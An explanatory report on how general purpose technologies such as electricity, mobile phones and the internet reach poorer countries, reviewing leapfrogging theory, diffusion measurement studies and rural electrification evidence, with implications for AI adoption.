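# How General Purpose Technologies Reach Poorer Countries, and What This Implies for Advanced AI

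## General purpose technologies and the idea of leapfrogging

A general purpose technology is one that spreads through most of an economy, keeps improving over decades and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the usual examples. These technologies matter for development because they change how whole economies produce and have reached some countries much later than others. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20.

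Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces elsewhere. The best-known case is the mobile phone in Africa, where most people who own one never had a landline. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, first to ask how latecomer countries might catch up with advanced ones and then to explain why technological leadership passes from one country to another. People now apply it rather loosely to AI's prospects in poor countries.

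### What counts as a general purpose technology

*General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) gives the standard definition. A general purpose technology spreads to most sectors, improves over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent and produce other things. The last two traits reinforce each other. For example, a better electric motor makes it worth designing new machines around it, and sales of those machines pay for better motors.

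Electricity meets all the criteria for a general purpose technology. Factories, homes and hospitals all use it, generators and motors improved for more than a century, and it led to the invention of nearly every device that plugs in. The internet meets the criteria almost as clearly.

Whether mobile phones count as a general purpose technology is more debatable. The World Bank lists steam power, electricity, and computers and the internet as past general purpose technologies but does not list phones separately, and one could treat the phone as a type of computer. But in many poor countries, the mobile phone was the first telephone most people owned and later their first computer. In those countries it meets the definition by itself, because farmers, traders, clinics and governments use it, it grew from voice calls to text messages to internet access, and new services depend on it.

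One of those services is mobile money, which lets customers keep a balance with a provider, usually a phone company, send money to others by phone, and deposit or withdraw cash at a local shop. M-Pesa in Kenya is a famous example. Mobile money does only one job, payment, so it is not a general purpose technology, and it owes much of its reach to the phones and networks it runs on. This report includes it alongside general purpose technologies to examine what one technology makes possible on top of another. This is directly relevant to AI, which will mostly reach people in poor countries through phones and connections they already have.

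The World Bank says AI "fits the bill" as a general purpose technology. In its survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States, businesses reported using AI to find information, draft text, translate, deal with customers, analyse data and write software. In competition mathematics, AI was well below the best human performers in 2021 but matched them in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. AI has also led to new applications in medical imaging, weather forecasting and tutoring.

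There is overwhelming evidence that AI is improving, but the evidence for its breadth is thinner in poor countries, where few people use it yet. The World Bank acknowledges that definitive proof of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find. The evidence for electricity would have looked much the same in its first years. Classing AI as a general purpose technology is therefore partly a forecast, though a reasonable one.

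### Where the leapfrogging argument comes from

*Economics of technological leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) traces the idea of leapfrogging to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote in the 1960s about the advantages of industrialising late. A latecomer could buy standardised machinery that others had perfected. But this advantage applied only to mature technologies, and a country that always waits for technologies to mature will stay behind.

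Soete (1985), in *International diffusion of technology, industrial development and technological leapfrogging*, took the question up as one about how technology spreads between countries. Three years later Soete and Carlota Perez argued that the best moment to enter is the beginning, when a new family of technologies is still unsettled. Lee sums up their case under three heads:

- Nobody has yet built specialised equipment for the new industry. Producers make small volumes on general machinery, so the newcomer does not face rivals with huge, efficient plants.
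- The technology performs erratically and no firm dominates it. People who can get at the underlying knowledge, and add to it, can enter more easily than they could later.
- Established producers have sunk money into the old technology and are reluctant to abandon it. The latecomer has no such investment to protect.

Perez and Soete called such a moment a window of opportunity.

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, built a formal model in which the leading country's success keeps it from switching to a new technology. The model has two countries, called Britain and the United States, with equally large workforces. Both can grow food equally well. Both can also manufacture goods, but productivity in manufacturing depends on experience. A worker using technology *i* makes A<sub>i</sub>(K) units, where K is the total the country has produced with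 that technology so far. Productivity rises quickly with early experience and more slowly later. The know-how stays within the country because people pass most of it on in person.

Consumers spend a share μ of their income, more than half, on manufactures. At the start Britain is so far ahead that it makes all the manufactures while America grows all the food. British workers then receive a share μ of world spending and American workers receive the remaining 1 − μ, so British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American wages. If μ is 0.6, a British worker earns one and a half times as much as an American worker.

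Now a second technology appears. Given equal experience it would beat the old one, but nobody has any experience of it. British firms compare what a beginner can make with it, A<sub>2</sub>(0), with what they already make by the old method, A<sub>1</sub>(K). The new method yields less, so they stay where they are. American firms pay lower wages and can undercut the British as long as

A<sub>2</sub>(0) / A<sub>1</sub>(K) > (1 − μ) / μ,

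which is two-thirds when μ is 0.6. Suppose the new technology starts at 80 percent of the old one's productivity. With the American wage set at 1 and Britain's old productivity also at 1, a unit costs 1.5 to make in Britain and 1/0.8, or 1.25, in America. America enters, gains practice on the steep early part of the curve, and in time passes Britain. Once American productivity is more than one and a half times Britain's, the two countries have swapped places completely.

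In the model, a far-sighted British firm does not gain by switching early, because what it learns benefits every firm in the country. Each firm does better to keep using the cheaper old method, so none of them switches. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government might do better by paying firms to switch.

Their historical example is the Netherlands, which had grown rich from shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the somewhat poorer English. In the figures they reproduce, Dutch income per person in 1700 was $440 at 1970 American prices, compared with $288 in Britain. By 1820, Britain had reached $454 and the Netherlands had fallen to $400. They also wondered in 1993 whether Japan was about to overtake the United States, but Japan's income per person never did so when measured at comparable prices.

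Their mechanism works only if the wage gap is large, the new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers, practice with the old technology helps little with the new one, and the new one is eventually much better. They also assume that beginners in both countries start at the same productivity level, A<sub>2</sub>(0), which was plausible for eighteenth-century England and Holland but is much less so for a country with unreliable power and few trained engineers. If those weaknesses cut the latecomer's starting productivity from 80 to 60 percent in the example above, its cost per unit rises to about 1.67, and low wages no longer offset its lower productivity.

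The model also concerns countries that make a technology's products for sale abroad. Most poor countries will mainly use AI products rather than export them. For these countries, low wages can discourage adoption instead of encouraging it, because a tool that saves an hour of labour saves less money where labour is cheap.

### Skipping, catching up and overtaking

People use "leapfrogging" for at least three different things.

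The narrowest meaning of leapfrogging is skipping a technology. A family that buys a mobile phone without ever having had a landline has skipped one, whether or not its income rises. In *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, Steinmueller (2001) defines leapfrogging similarly, as bypassing stages of investment or skill-building that countries previously had to pass through. For example, people can now become programmers without learning to punch cards for a mainframe computer, which programmers had to do before 1970.

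Catching up in use means closing the gap in how much people use a technology. A country can do this without skipping any stage, for example by extending an ordinary electricity grid to every village, as richer countries did. Skipping a stage also does not guarantee catching up, because a country can go straight to mobile phones and still use them far less than rich countries do.

Brezis and colleagues used "leapfrogging" to mean overtaking in income. This is by far the most demanding sense of the word, and the evidence for it comes from countries that learned to produce the new technology competitively. Lee, who draws largely on East Asian industries, distinguishes two kinds of latecomers. Some skip a stage and go straight to the best technology that leading firms already use. Others adopt an emerging technology before the leaders do, which can put them ahead, but the technology is still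 costly and unreliable at that point. Lee also insists that firms need the capacity to absorb new knowledge before they try either approach.

Much of the optimism about leapfrogging shifts from the narrowest sense of the word to the widest. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, credits mobile phones with driving digital change across Africa, then adds that much of the continent's digital promise remains unfulfilled (Chakravorti, in Tufts's *Digital Planet*). Both statements can be true, because the first concerns skipping and the second concerns jobs and growth. Luc Soete, who did as much as anyone to launch the argument, later described a tendency to take opportunities for leapfrogging for granted (Soete, in *Science, Technology and Development*). The word is most useful when it refers only to skipping, and "catching up" and "overtaking" are used for the other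 senses.

### Complements, or what a country cannot skip

Complements are the other things a technology needs to be useful, such as electricity, skills, data, management and law. As Steinmueller observes, a technology rarely works on its own, and the complements that buyers in rich countries take for granted may be missing elsewhere.

A medical AI tool in Nigeria systematically recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from high-income countries. It had learned medical norms that the World Bank describes as more appropriate for Los Angeles than for Lagos. A clinic with steady electricity, a fast connection and a capable nurse could still have received poor advice, because the tool lacked data on local patients and practice, a complement that is easy to overlook.

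Complements also limit leapfrogging. A country can skip an older technology that the newer one replaces, but not one that the newer one depends on. Mobile phones make copper telephone lines unnecessary, for example, but they still need electricity for charging. The same applies to skills. Steinmueller notes that software for laying out printed circuit boards made the skill of drafting them by hand largely irrelevant, whereas firms making tiny circuits for watches still benefited from earlier experience of miniaturisation. To assess a claim that AI will let a country leapfrog, it therefore helps to identify what AI replaces and what it depends on. A chatbot may provide some of the advice that a scarce agricultural expert would give, but farmers still need seed, roads and buyers.

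### Which countries count as poor

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, which is the income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad, divided by its population. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current limits, which use income in 2025 and apply until the end of June 2027:

| Group | Income per person in 2025 |
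|---|---|
| Low-income | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle-income | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle-income | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High-income | More than $14,375 |

About 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries. A country at the top of the middle-income range has twelve times the income per person of one at the bottom, so an average for the whole range can hide large differences. The low-income group has shrunk from 30 percent of classified economies in 1987 to 11 percent now, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

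Countries can change income groups every July, and not always because they have grown richer. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7 percent, which raised its estimated income per person. Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. A rise in AI use in lower-middle-income countries from one year to the next may therefore partly reflect a change in which countries belong to the group.

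### Three questions about AI

How soon will AI first reach these countries, and how soon will people use it routinely? Will it come as the same general assistants that people use in rich countries, or as what the World Bank calls small AI, cheap tools for particular tasks that work on ordinary phones and weak connections? And who will notice when it fails? Somebody had to notice that the Nigerian tool was ordering too many tests before anyone could correct it. A country's ability to detect, investigate and correct such harm, and to compensate the people affected, is its oversight capacity, which is also a complement.

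## Measuring how fast and how deeply a technology spreads

A country can get a technology early but never use it much, or the reverse. The first economists to measure the spread of technologies tracked the share of potential users who had adopted one, a simpler measure than either the date of arrival or the amount of use.

### The S-shaped curve

In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches asked why farmers in some parts of the United States had switched to hybrid seed corn much earlier than farmers elsewhere. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same kind of curve to the figures for each state and for smaller crop-reporting districts. The curve is the logistic, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, like a stretched letter S. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, write it as

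Y<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>1</sub> / (1 + exp(−(δ<sub>2</sub> + δ<sub>3</sub>t)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The other symbols are:

- t is time, usually in years.
- Y<sub>t</sub> is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t.
- δ<sub>1</sub> is the ceiling, the share who will have adopted it in the end.
- δ<sub>2</sub> moves the whole curve earlier or later.
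- δ<sub>3</sub> is the speed of adoption.

Adoption reaches half the ceiling at t = −δ<sub>2</sub>/δ<sub>3</sub>. If 90 percent of farmers will eventually plant the new seed, δ<sub>2</sub> is −5 and δ<sub>3</sub> is 0.5, then 4 percent of farmers plant it in year 4, 45 percent in year 10 and 86 percent in year 16. Most of the change happens between years 4 and 16.

Griliches (1960) used the curve to describe each district by its starting date, speed and final level, and then examined why districts differed on each. The three are hard to tell apart early on. If 5 percent of a country's firms use a technology today, adoption may eventually reach 90 percent or level off at 6 percent, and the first few years of data will fit both outcomes about equally well.

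Economists have several explanations for the S shape. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, so news spreads slowly while there are few users. Firms may differ in their costs and expected profits, so adoption becomes worthwhile for them at different times. Early users may also try rival versions until one looks like the winner, which everyone else then copies. Each of these processes produces an S, so a good fit does not show which one is at work. The difference matters to governments because an information campaign helps when people haven't heard of a technology but does little when adopting it isn't yet worthwhile. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches acknowledged that time in the logistic is "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the formula rises as years pass, with no terms for prices, incomes or roads.

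### What a count of adopters leaves out

A count of adopters includes a firm whether one of its employees uses a computer or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri use payment cards to illustrate the problem. The number of card payments per person equals the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. If 60 percent of people hold cards in each of two countries, but cardholders use them ten times a month in one country and once a month in the other, a count of adopters shows no difference between the two.

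How intensively a country uses a technology can matter a great deal for incomes. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that around 1910, most of the productivity gap between different countries' cotton mills came from how intensively they used their spindles and looms, even though all of these countries had adopted mechanical spinning.

Surveys rarely measure how much each adopter uses a technology, so the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used national totals, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or tonnes of steel, to build a database of 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. These totals combine the number of users with the amount each one uses, and they mostly do not follow an S-shaped curve. When Comin, Hobijn and a colleague fitted logistic curves to an early version of the data, the fit was poor in 53 percent of the 3,921 cases they could judge. Often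 the totals had no fixed ceiling, because a country can keep adding trucks, flights and cash machines for decades after everyone has access to them. In Tanzania, cars per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

National totals allow a simple comparison called the usage lag, which is how many years earlier a leading country had the same level of use as another country. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Because usage lags are always in years, one can compare computers with electricity, or either of them with income.

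But a usage lag combines how late a technology arrives with how much people use it afterward. Uruguay's 41-year lag could mean that electricity arrived late, that Uruguayans used less of it once it arrived, or both.

### Separating late arrival from light use

Comin and Hobijn found a way to separate when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it. On a graph of electricity production over time, with a logarithmic scale for production, the lines for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya look like the same line shifted sideways and down. A sideways shift means the technology came later, and a downward shift means the country uses less of it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) concentrated on the sideways shifts, and Comin and Martí Mestieri later added the downward ones.

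A simplified version of their equation is

y = β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>t + β<sub>3</sub> ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t is the current year, τ is the year the technology was invented, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between invention and arrival in the country. So t − τ − D is the number of years the country has had the technology. For a given technology, the steady trend β<sub>2</sub> and the bend β<sub>3</sub> are the same in every country, while the height β<sub>1</sub> and the lag D vary by country.

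Researchers can infer when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its adoption curve, even without a record of, say, the first power station. If a technology invented in 1900 reached one country after 10 years and another after 40, then by 1950 the first country has had it for 40 years and the second for 10. The last term of the equation grows at a rate of β<sub>3</sub> divided by the years since arrival, so in 1950 it is growing four times as fast in the second country and slowing more sharply. A curve that still bends strongly therefore indicates recent adoption. After many decades, both curves are nearly straight, and any remaining gap between them is a difference in height.

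That remaining gap, after some rescaling, is the intensity of use. The full model also adjusts for income, since richer people buy more of nearly everything. A low intensity therefore means that a country uses less of a technology than expected, given its income and when it adopted the technology.

The method depends on the assumption that the bend is the same in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let it vary, they could not reject a common bend for 94 percent of their country-technology pairs. In practice, the data often begin too late to show any bend, and the equation then gives impossible results, such as a country adopting a technology decades before its invention. Comin and Hobijn could use about two-thirds of their estimates.

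### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 47 years. Newer technologies had shorter lags, and this trend began long before computers or post-war globalisation. In their model, differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. They also found that Japan, and later the fast-growing economies of East Asia, closed much of their gap in adoption lags during the decades when they grew fastest.

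Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this to 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimated both quantities. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with all the others. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 0.8 percent shorter in the rich countries and 1.1 percent shorter in the rest, so poorer countries were catching up in how soon they got new technologies.

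Intensity of use in poorer countries, by contrast, fell relative to the rich group by 0.5 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. Over a century that compounds to a drop of about 40 percent, so poorer countries typically used a technology from the 1980s much less, relative to rich countries, than one from the 1880s.

Comin and Mestieri then put these two trends into a model of economic growth. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grew by a factor of 3.9. In the model, the spread of technologies alone increases the ratio by a factor of 2.95, about 75 percent of the actual figure. Late arrival and less intensive use of technologies each explain about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags should have narrowed the income gap. When the model held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the income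 ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

This result comes from an accounting exercise, which does not identify a cause. Intensity of use reflects everything about a country and a technology that keeps use low, including taxes, missing roads and a lack of credit. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why it diverged. In their model, they also treat the 25 technologies as typical of everything invented in two centuries.

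Poverty seems to explain only a small part of the divergence. The main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. If demand rises faster than that, poor countries will seem to use too little technology when they are only poor. Comin and Mestieri estimated the relationship from the long histories of the United States, Britain and France, where demand rose between 1.6 and 2 times as fast as income. Accounting for this reduced the divergence from 0.50 to 0.44 percent a year.

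### Estimates for 31 technologies

The most recent study of this kind is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property. It applies the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, and adds solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. 2G carries calls and text messages, while 3G and 4G made mobile internet practical. The table gives the study's averages for some of the technologies most relevant here.

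| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with usable estimates | Average adoption lag (years) | Log intensity of use | Intensity relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landline telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | −1.26 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | −0.77 | 46% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | −0.84 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | −0.83 | 44% |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 0.10 | 110% |
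| 3G | 2001 | 43 | 7 | −0.02 | 98% |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 0.30 | 135% |

The method expresses intensity as a logarithm, with the average of the same 17 rich countries set to zero, so a positive value means more intensive use than in those countries. Raising e to that value converts it to a percentage. For electricity, exp(−0.77) is 0.46, so the average country uses electricity 46 percent as intensively as the rich countries do. The figure is 44 percent for the internet, from exp(−0.83), and 135 percent for 4G, from exp(0.30).

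Countries vary widely around these averages. For electricity, intensity is 20 percent in a country at the 10th percentile and 96 percent in one at the 90th.

Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones, but this figure understates the gap. Of the 1,275 estimates behind it, 347 come from the advanced economies themselves, whose logarithms average zero by construction. Without them, the average logarithm would be about −0.85, which corresponds to 43 percent. The paper's own regression for developing economies alone gives 44 percent.

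For some technologies, the results depend heavily on which estimates pass the checks for plausibility and precision. Comin and Mestieri had usable estimates of fertiliser use for 92 countries and put the average intensity at 38 percent. Fink and colleagues kept only 20 countries and got 95 percent. The estimates for electricity and the internet differ by only a few percentage points between the two papers, so they deserve more trust.

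The abstract may mislabel the second period when it reports that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The only post-2000 technologies in the data are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years, which is closer to the reported 15.

The starting point for measuring lags also varies between technologies. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, which is partly why their average lag is 37 years. They date 4G from the start of commercial service in Norway in 2009, when the engineering was finished and the equipment was on sale. The lag for 4G would be longer if they had dated it from its first laboratory demonstration.

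Recent technologies are also too new to have very long measured lags. Some countries took 70 years to adopt electricity, but a lag that long can't yet be observed for the internet, and countries that have not adopted a technology are left out of its average. The fall in lags since the nineteenth century is far too large for these problems to explain, but they and ordinary error could produce the difference between a lag of 7 years and one of 2. For at least a tenth of the countries with usable 4G estimates, the estimated arrival date is a year or more before the technology's launch.

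### Do the mobile figures show leapfrogging?

Fink and colleagues call the results for 2G, 3G and 4G "compelling evidence of technological leapfrogging". In their account, developing countries bypassed landlines and took up mobile networks more intensively than advanced economies did. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) uses these estimates to support one of its main findings, that the gap in intensity of use widened for most of two centuries but is now narrowing.

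The three series count people who live within reach of a signal. A farmer with no phone who lives near a 4G mast counts as much as a student who watches videos all day. Coverage rises when a company builds a mast, even if nobody subscribes, and many people with a signal do not use it. The paper defines intensity as how much a country uses a technology after adopting it, but it has no data on this for mobile networks.

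The advantage disappears in the data that count phones, where the intensity for cellphones is 43 percent, slightly below that for electricity. This comparison is not quite fair, because the paper's cellphone figures come from the older database, which Comin and Hobijn released in 2009, while its coverage figures run to 2023. People in poor countries have bought a great many phones since 2009. Even so, network coverage in 2023 is poor evidence of how much people used the network.

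Coverage also fits awkwardly into the model. The equation describes quantities such as kilowatt-hours, which can keep growing as a country gets richer, whereas coverage cannot exceed 100 percent of the population. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the chapter of the report that presents these results, places 2G, 3G and 4G coverage on the upper, flattening part of an S-curve. Advanced economies already cover nearly all of their people, so 135 percent cannot mean that poorer countries cover a much larger share. The excess must come from the model's adjustments for income and timing.

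The reversal is also based on little data. Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity in developing economies fell by 0.29 percent for each later year of invention. Among those invented after 1990, it rose by 1.2 percent, but this group consists of only three mobile network technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G. For 2G, only 23 of 110 countries have usable estimates. Advanced economies have just 15 intensity estimates across all three networks, about five countries for each, and all other countries are measured against these.

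The evidence on how quickly technologies arrive has a similar weakness. For technologies invented after 1990, lags appear to have shortened faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, which would reverse the older pattern of convergence. But the comparison includes only 12 observations for advanced economies, which is too few to establish a change in either direction, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

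Wind power is better evidence that the gap in use can close. Its series measures electricity generated, and the average intensity is 99 percent, although this average covers only 32 countries. According to WIPO's chapter, part of the narrowing may reflect the low cost and easy scaling of the newer technologies, and the chapter's list of technologies is incomplete. Its estimates leave out generative AI, which has too short a history for this method.

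The older series also provides modest evidence of leapfrogging. The average country used cellphones at 43 percent of the intensity of advanced economies, but landlines at only 28 percent. The two averages cover different sets of countries, but they are what one would expect if many people skipped landlines. Even so, poorer countries were still well short of catching up in their use of either technology.

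In other settings, experience with an old technology seems to help with its successor. Comin and Hobijn compared 11 technologies with the ones they replaced, in 15 rich countries, and found that more use of the old technology generally went with more use of the new one, after allowing for income, education and openness to trade. Steelmaking was an exception. This is evidence against the idea that having less of the old technology is usually an advantage, though the study provides little evidence about poor countries that never had much of it.

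### The technology matters more than the country

An adoption lag can be long because the country is slow to adopt technologies in general or because the technology is slow to spread anywhere. Fink and colleagues found that the country alone accounts for 28 percent of the variation in adoption lags, the technology alone for 58 percent, and the two together for 72 percent. Comin and Hobijn, with about half as many technologies, had attributed 18 percent to the country and 54 percent to the technology.

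Some of the share attributed to the technology is due to the era in which it was invented. The data run from the spinning machines of 1779 to 4G, and news of the early inventions travelled slowly, by ship, mail and newspaper. But technologies from the same few decades also differ a great deal. The average lag is 56 years for solar cells (1954), 23 years for wind power (1978) and 6 years for the internet (1983).

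Africa has adopted most technologies at least ten years later than the world average, but the same African country may be decades late with one technology and only a few years late with another. According to WIPO, this is because some technologies run on existing networks, while others, such as electric cars, need new charging stations and a stronger grid.

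## Electricity: why the grid spreads slowly

Electricity needs its own network of power stations, high-voltage lines, transformers and wires to each home, and most of the spending comes before the first customer pays a bill. This is one reason electricity took an average of about 49 years to arrive in a country, far longer than mobile phones or the internet. The other reason is that in many poor countries the utility, the company that distributes power, sells it for less than it costs, so each new customer adds to its losses.

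### The cost of the wires

Economists call electricity distribution a natural monopoly, because the average cost falls as more customers share a network and it would be wasteful to build two. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, measured how quickly the cost falls, using construction budgets from villages in western Kenya. If M is the number of homes that one project connects, the cost per home in dollars is roughly

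2,453/M + 999 − 3.2M

The first term is the fixed cost of the local line, which the homes share. Connecting one home costs about $3,450, while connecting ten costs about $1,210 each. At full coverage, about 85 homes in the average community, the cost falls to $739 each. These figures exclude the transformer and the larger line that feeds it, which the government had already built. Most rural households in Kenya have incomes below $1,000 per person a year.

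*The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman, 2010) reports that a power line is cheaper to build where there is an existing line nearby, homes stand close together, and the terrain is gentle. In the Kenyan villages, a connection at full coverage cost $657 where the land was flatter and $839 where it was hillier. A utility trying to keep costs down will therefore start with towns and the villages around them. The last homes it connects are the most expensive to reach, and their owners are usually the least able to pay.

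### How a utility loses money on its customers

*The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2020) traces the losses to a social norm that everyone deserves electricity whether or not they pay for it. In this account, the norm leads governments to set low prices and tolerate theft and unpaid bills, so the utility loses money on every unit it sells. When government support eventually runs short, the utility cuts the hours of supply. The cuts affect people who pay as well as those who don't, so paying brings no better service and people have even less reason to pay.

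Their main evidence comes from Bihar, an Indian state of about 100 million people. In 2018–19 the utility there bought power at 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and charged households about 3.8 cents. Of every 100 kilowatt-hours it bought, about 10 were lost in transmission and about 20 went to people who received no bill, many of them through illegal connections. Customers left about 15 percent of the billed amount unpaid. The utility was therefore paid for only about 60 kilowatt-hours, and it collected $2.30 for power that had cost it $6.80. State subsidies could raise that to at most $5.80, because the state subsidizes only billed power.

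Utilities in poorer countries commonly charge too little to cover their costs, even before accounting for theft. In Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, the average price was 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the power needed to deliver one kilowatt-hour cost 7.8 cents. Expanding the grid can worsen utilities' finances for a while. Across 142 countries from 1990 to 2014, the share of power lost before it could be billed was highest, at about 25 percent, where about 40 percent of people had access to electricity.

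The same thing can happen with connection fees. Kenya Power, the national utility, put the cost of a rural connection at $1,435 but could charge only $398. In 2013 the government refused to let it charge $796, and the company announced it would connect only rural homes a single cable away from a line. Connections resumed after the government agreed to cover the difference for a time.

A utility that cannot raise prices or disconnect customers can still sell less power. In rural and small-town Bihar, homes and businesses received an average of 17 hours of electricity a day in 2017–18, and areas that paid in full got slightly less than areas that paid nothing. India had power to spare in 2018, when its coal plants ran at about 55 percent of capacity. Shortages of power stations do matter in some other countries, including Nigeria.

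Burgess and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the losses than for their cause. About three-quarters of the 7,071 households they surveyed thought a penalty for a late bill or an illegal connection was unlikely. That could reflect a belief that electricity is a right, but people would give the same answer if the utility never disconnected anyone. In Bihar's large towns, the utility collects over 90 percent of what customers owe, so payment can be high even in a state where people supposedly hold this belief. Poverty doesn't fully explain the losses either. Heavy users were no better at paying their bills than light users, and poor households spent nearly three times as much on mobile phones as on electricity.

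### What a connection is worth

Governments could justify these losses if electricity made people sufficiently better off. Three studies of rural electrification have given quite different answers.

Lee and colleagues ran their experiment in 150 Kenyan communities where every home was within 600 metres of a transformer but about 95 percent had no connection. They sampled 2,289 unconnected households. In 75 randomly selected communities, households had eight weeks to accept a reduced connection price, and the size of the reduction varied randomly between communities. Households in the other 75 faced the normal price.

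| Price of a connection | Share of households that connected |
|---|---|
| $398 (normal price) | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | About 95% |

Demand was well below the government's forecast. From this demand, the researchers estimated that a connection was worth an average of $147 to a household, about a fifth of the $739 it cost to provide at full coverage. Newly connected homes used only about 11 kilowatt-hours a month. Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection detected no gains in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores, although people worked somewhat longer hours and reported greater life satisfaction.

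Eight weeks is a short time for a poor family to raise $171. Asked hypothetically about that price, 58 percent of households said they would accept it with no deadline, but only 27 percent would if they had to pay within six weeks, so lack of credit probably reduced demand. But even the answers without a deadline, which people may well have exaggerated, imply an average value of about $447, which is less than the cost.

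The value of a connection also depends on how much power the household will use. The researchers estimate that a connection is worth between $98 and $293 to a household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a month, but at least $1,857 to one that uses 190, the average in Nairobi.

Dinkelman found much larger benefits in KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province where the national utility, Eskom, connected about 470,000 households for free after apartheid. Costs and local politics influenced which communities Eskom connected first, so a simple comparison of places with and without power would be misleading. Dinkelman instead used the slope of the land to predict which communities were connected, because steep land makes power lines more expensive but should not otherwise have much effect on jobs in an area with little productive farming. Using the 1996 and 2001 censuses, Dinkelman estimated that electrification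 raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points, from about 7 percent. Electric cooking and lighting probably reduced the time women spent on housework and gathering firewood, and some women may have started small businesses at home.

Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, re-examined the data and found that slope was related to employment even in places that had not received electricity. Slope also affected roads, which can create jobs by themselves, and only weakly predicted which communities Eskom connected. Electrification may still have helped women find work in KwaZulu-Natal, but the 9.5-point figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

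Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light*, studied an Indian electrification programme that reached more than 400,000 villages from 2005 onward. In its first phase, a village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of more than 300 people, so they compared villages just above and just below that limit. The programme raised spending per person by at most 2 percent in villages that narrowly qualified. But only about 1 in 13 of those villages gained commercial power because of the programme, so the effect could have been larger where electricity arrived. After adjusting for this, Burlig and Preonas could rule out a gain in spending per person of more than 26 percent from fully electrifying a village of that size.

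They also compared districts that joined the programme early with the rest, which let them study larger villages. They estimated that full electrification would return 0 percent a year over 20 years in a village of 300 people, 13 percent in one of 1,000 and 33 percent in one of 2,000. A common standard for a worthwhile public project is a return of 10 to 12 percent a year. Larger villages have lower costs per home, and only they showed signs of new business activity, though the estimates for them are very imprecise.

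### Why the estimates differ

Village size and research methods each explain some of the disagreement. Studies that rely on geography, such as Dinkelman's, tend to find larger benefits than experiments do, possibly because terrain that suits power lines also gets more roads and other investment.

The programmes also differed. In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development* (2019), Lee, Miguel and Wolfram point out that Brazil built power stations and expanded its transmission lines from 2,359 kilometres in 1950 to 167,443 in 2000. Schools, clinics and firms gained electricity, and researchers measured the results for whole counties over decades. In the Kenyan experiment, researchers connected homes to the grid and tracked the households for less than three years. They could not learn from it what happens when an entire region gets reliable power, or when factories reorganise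 around electric motors.

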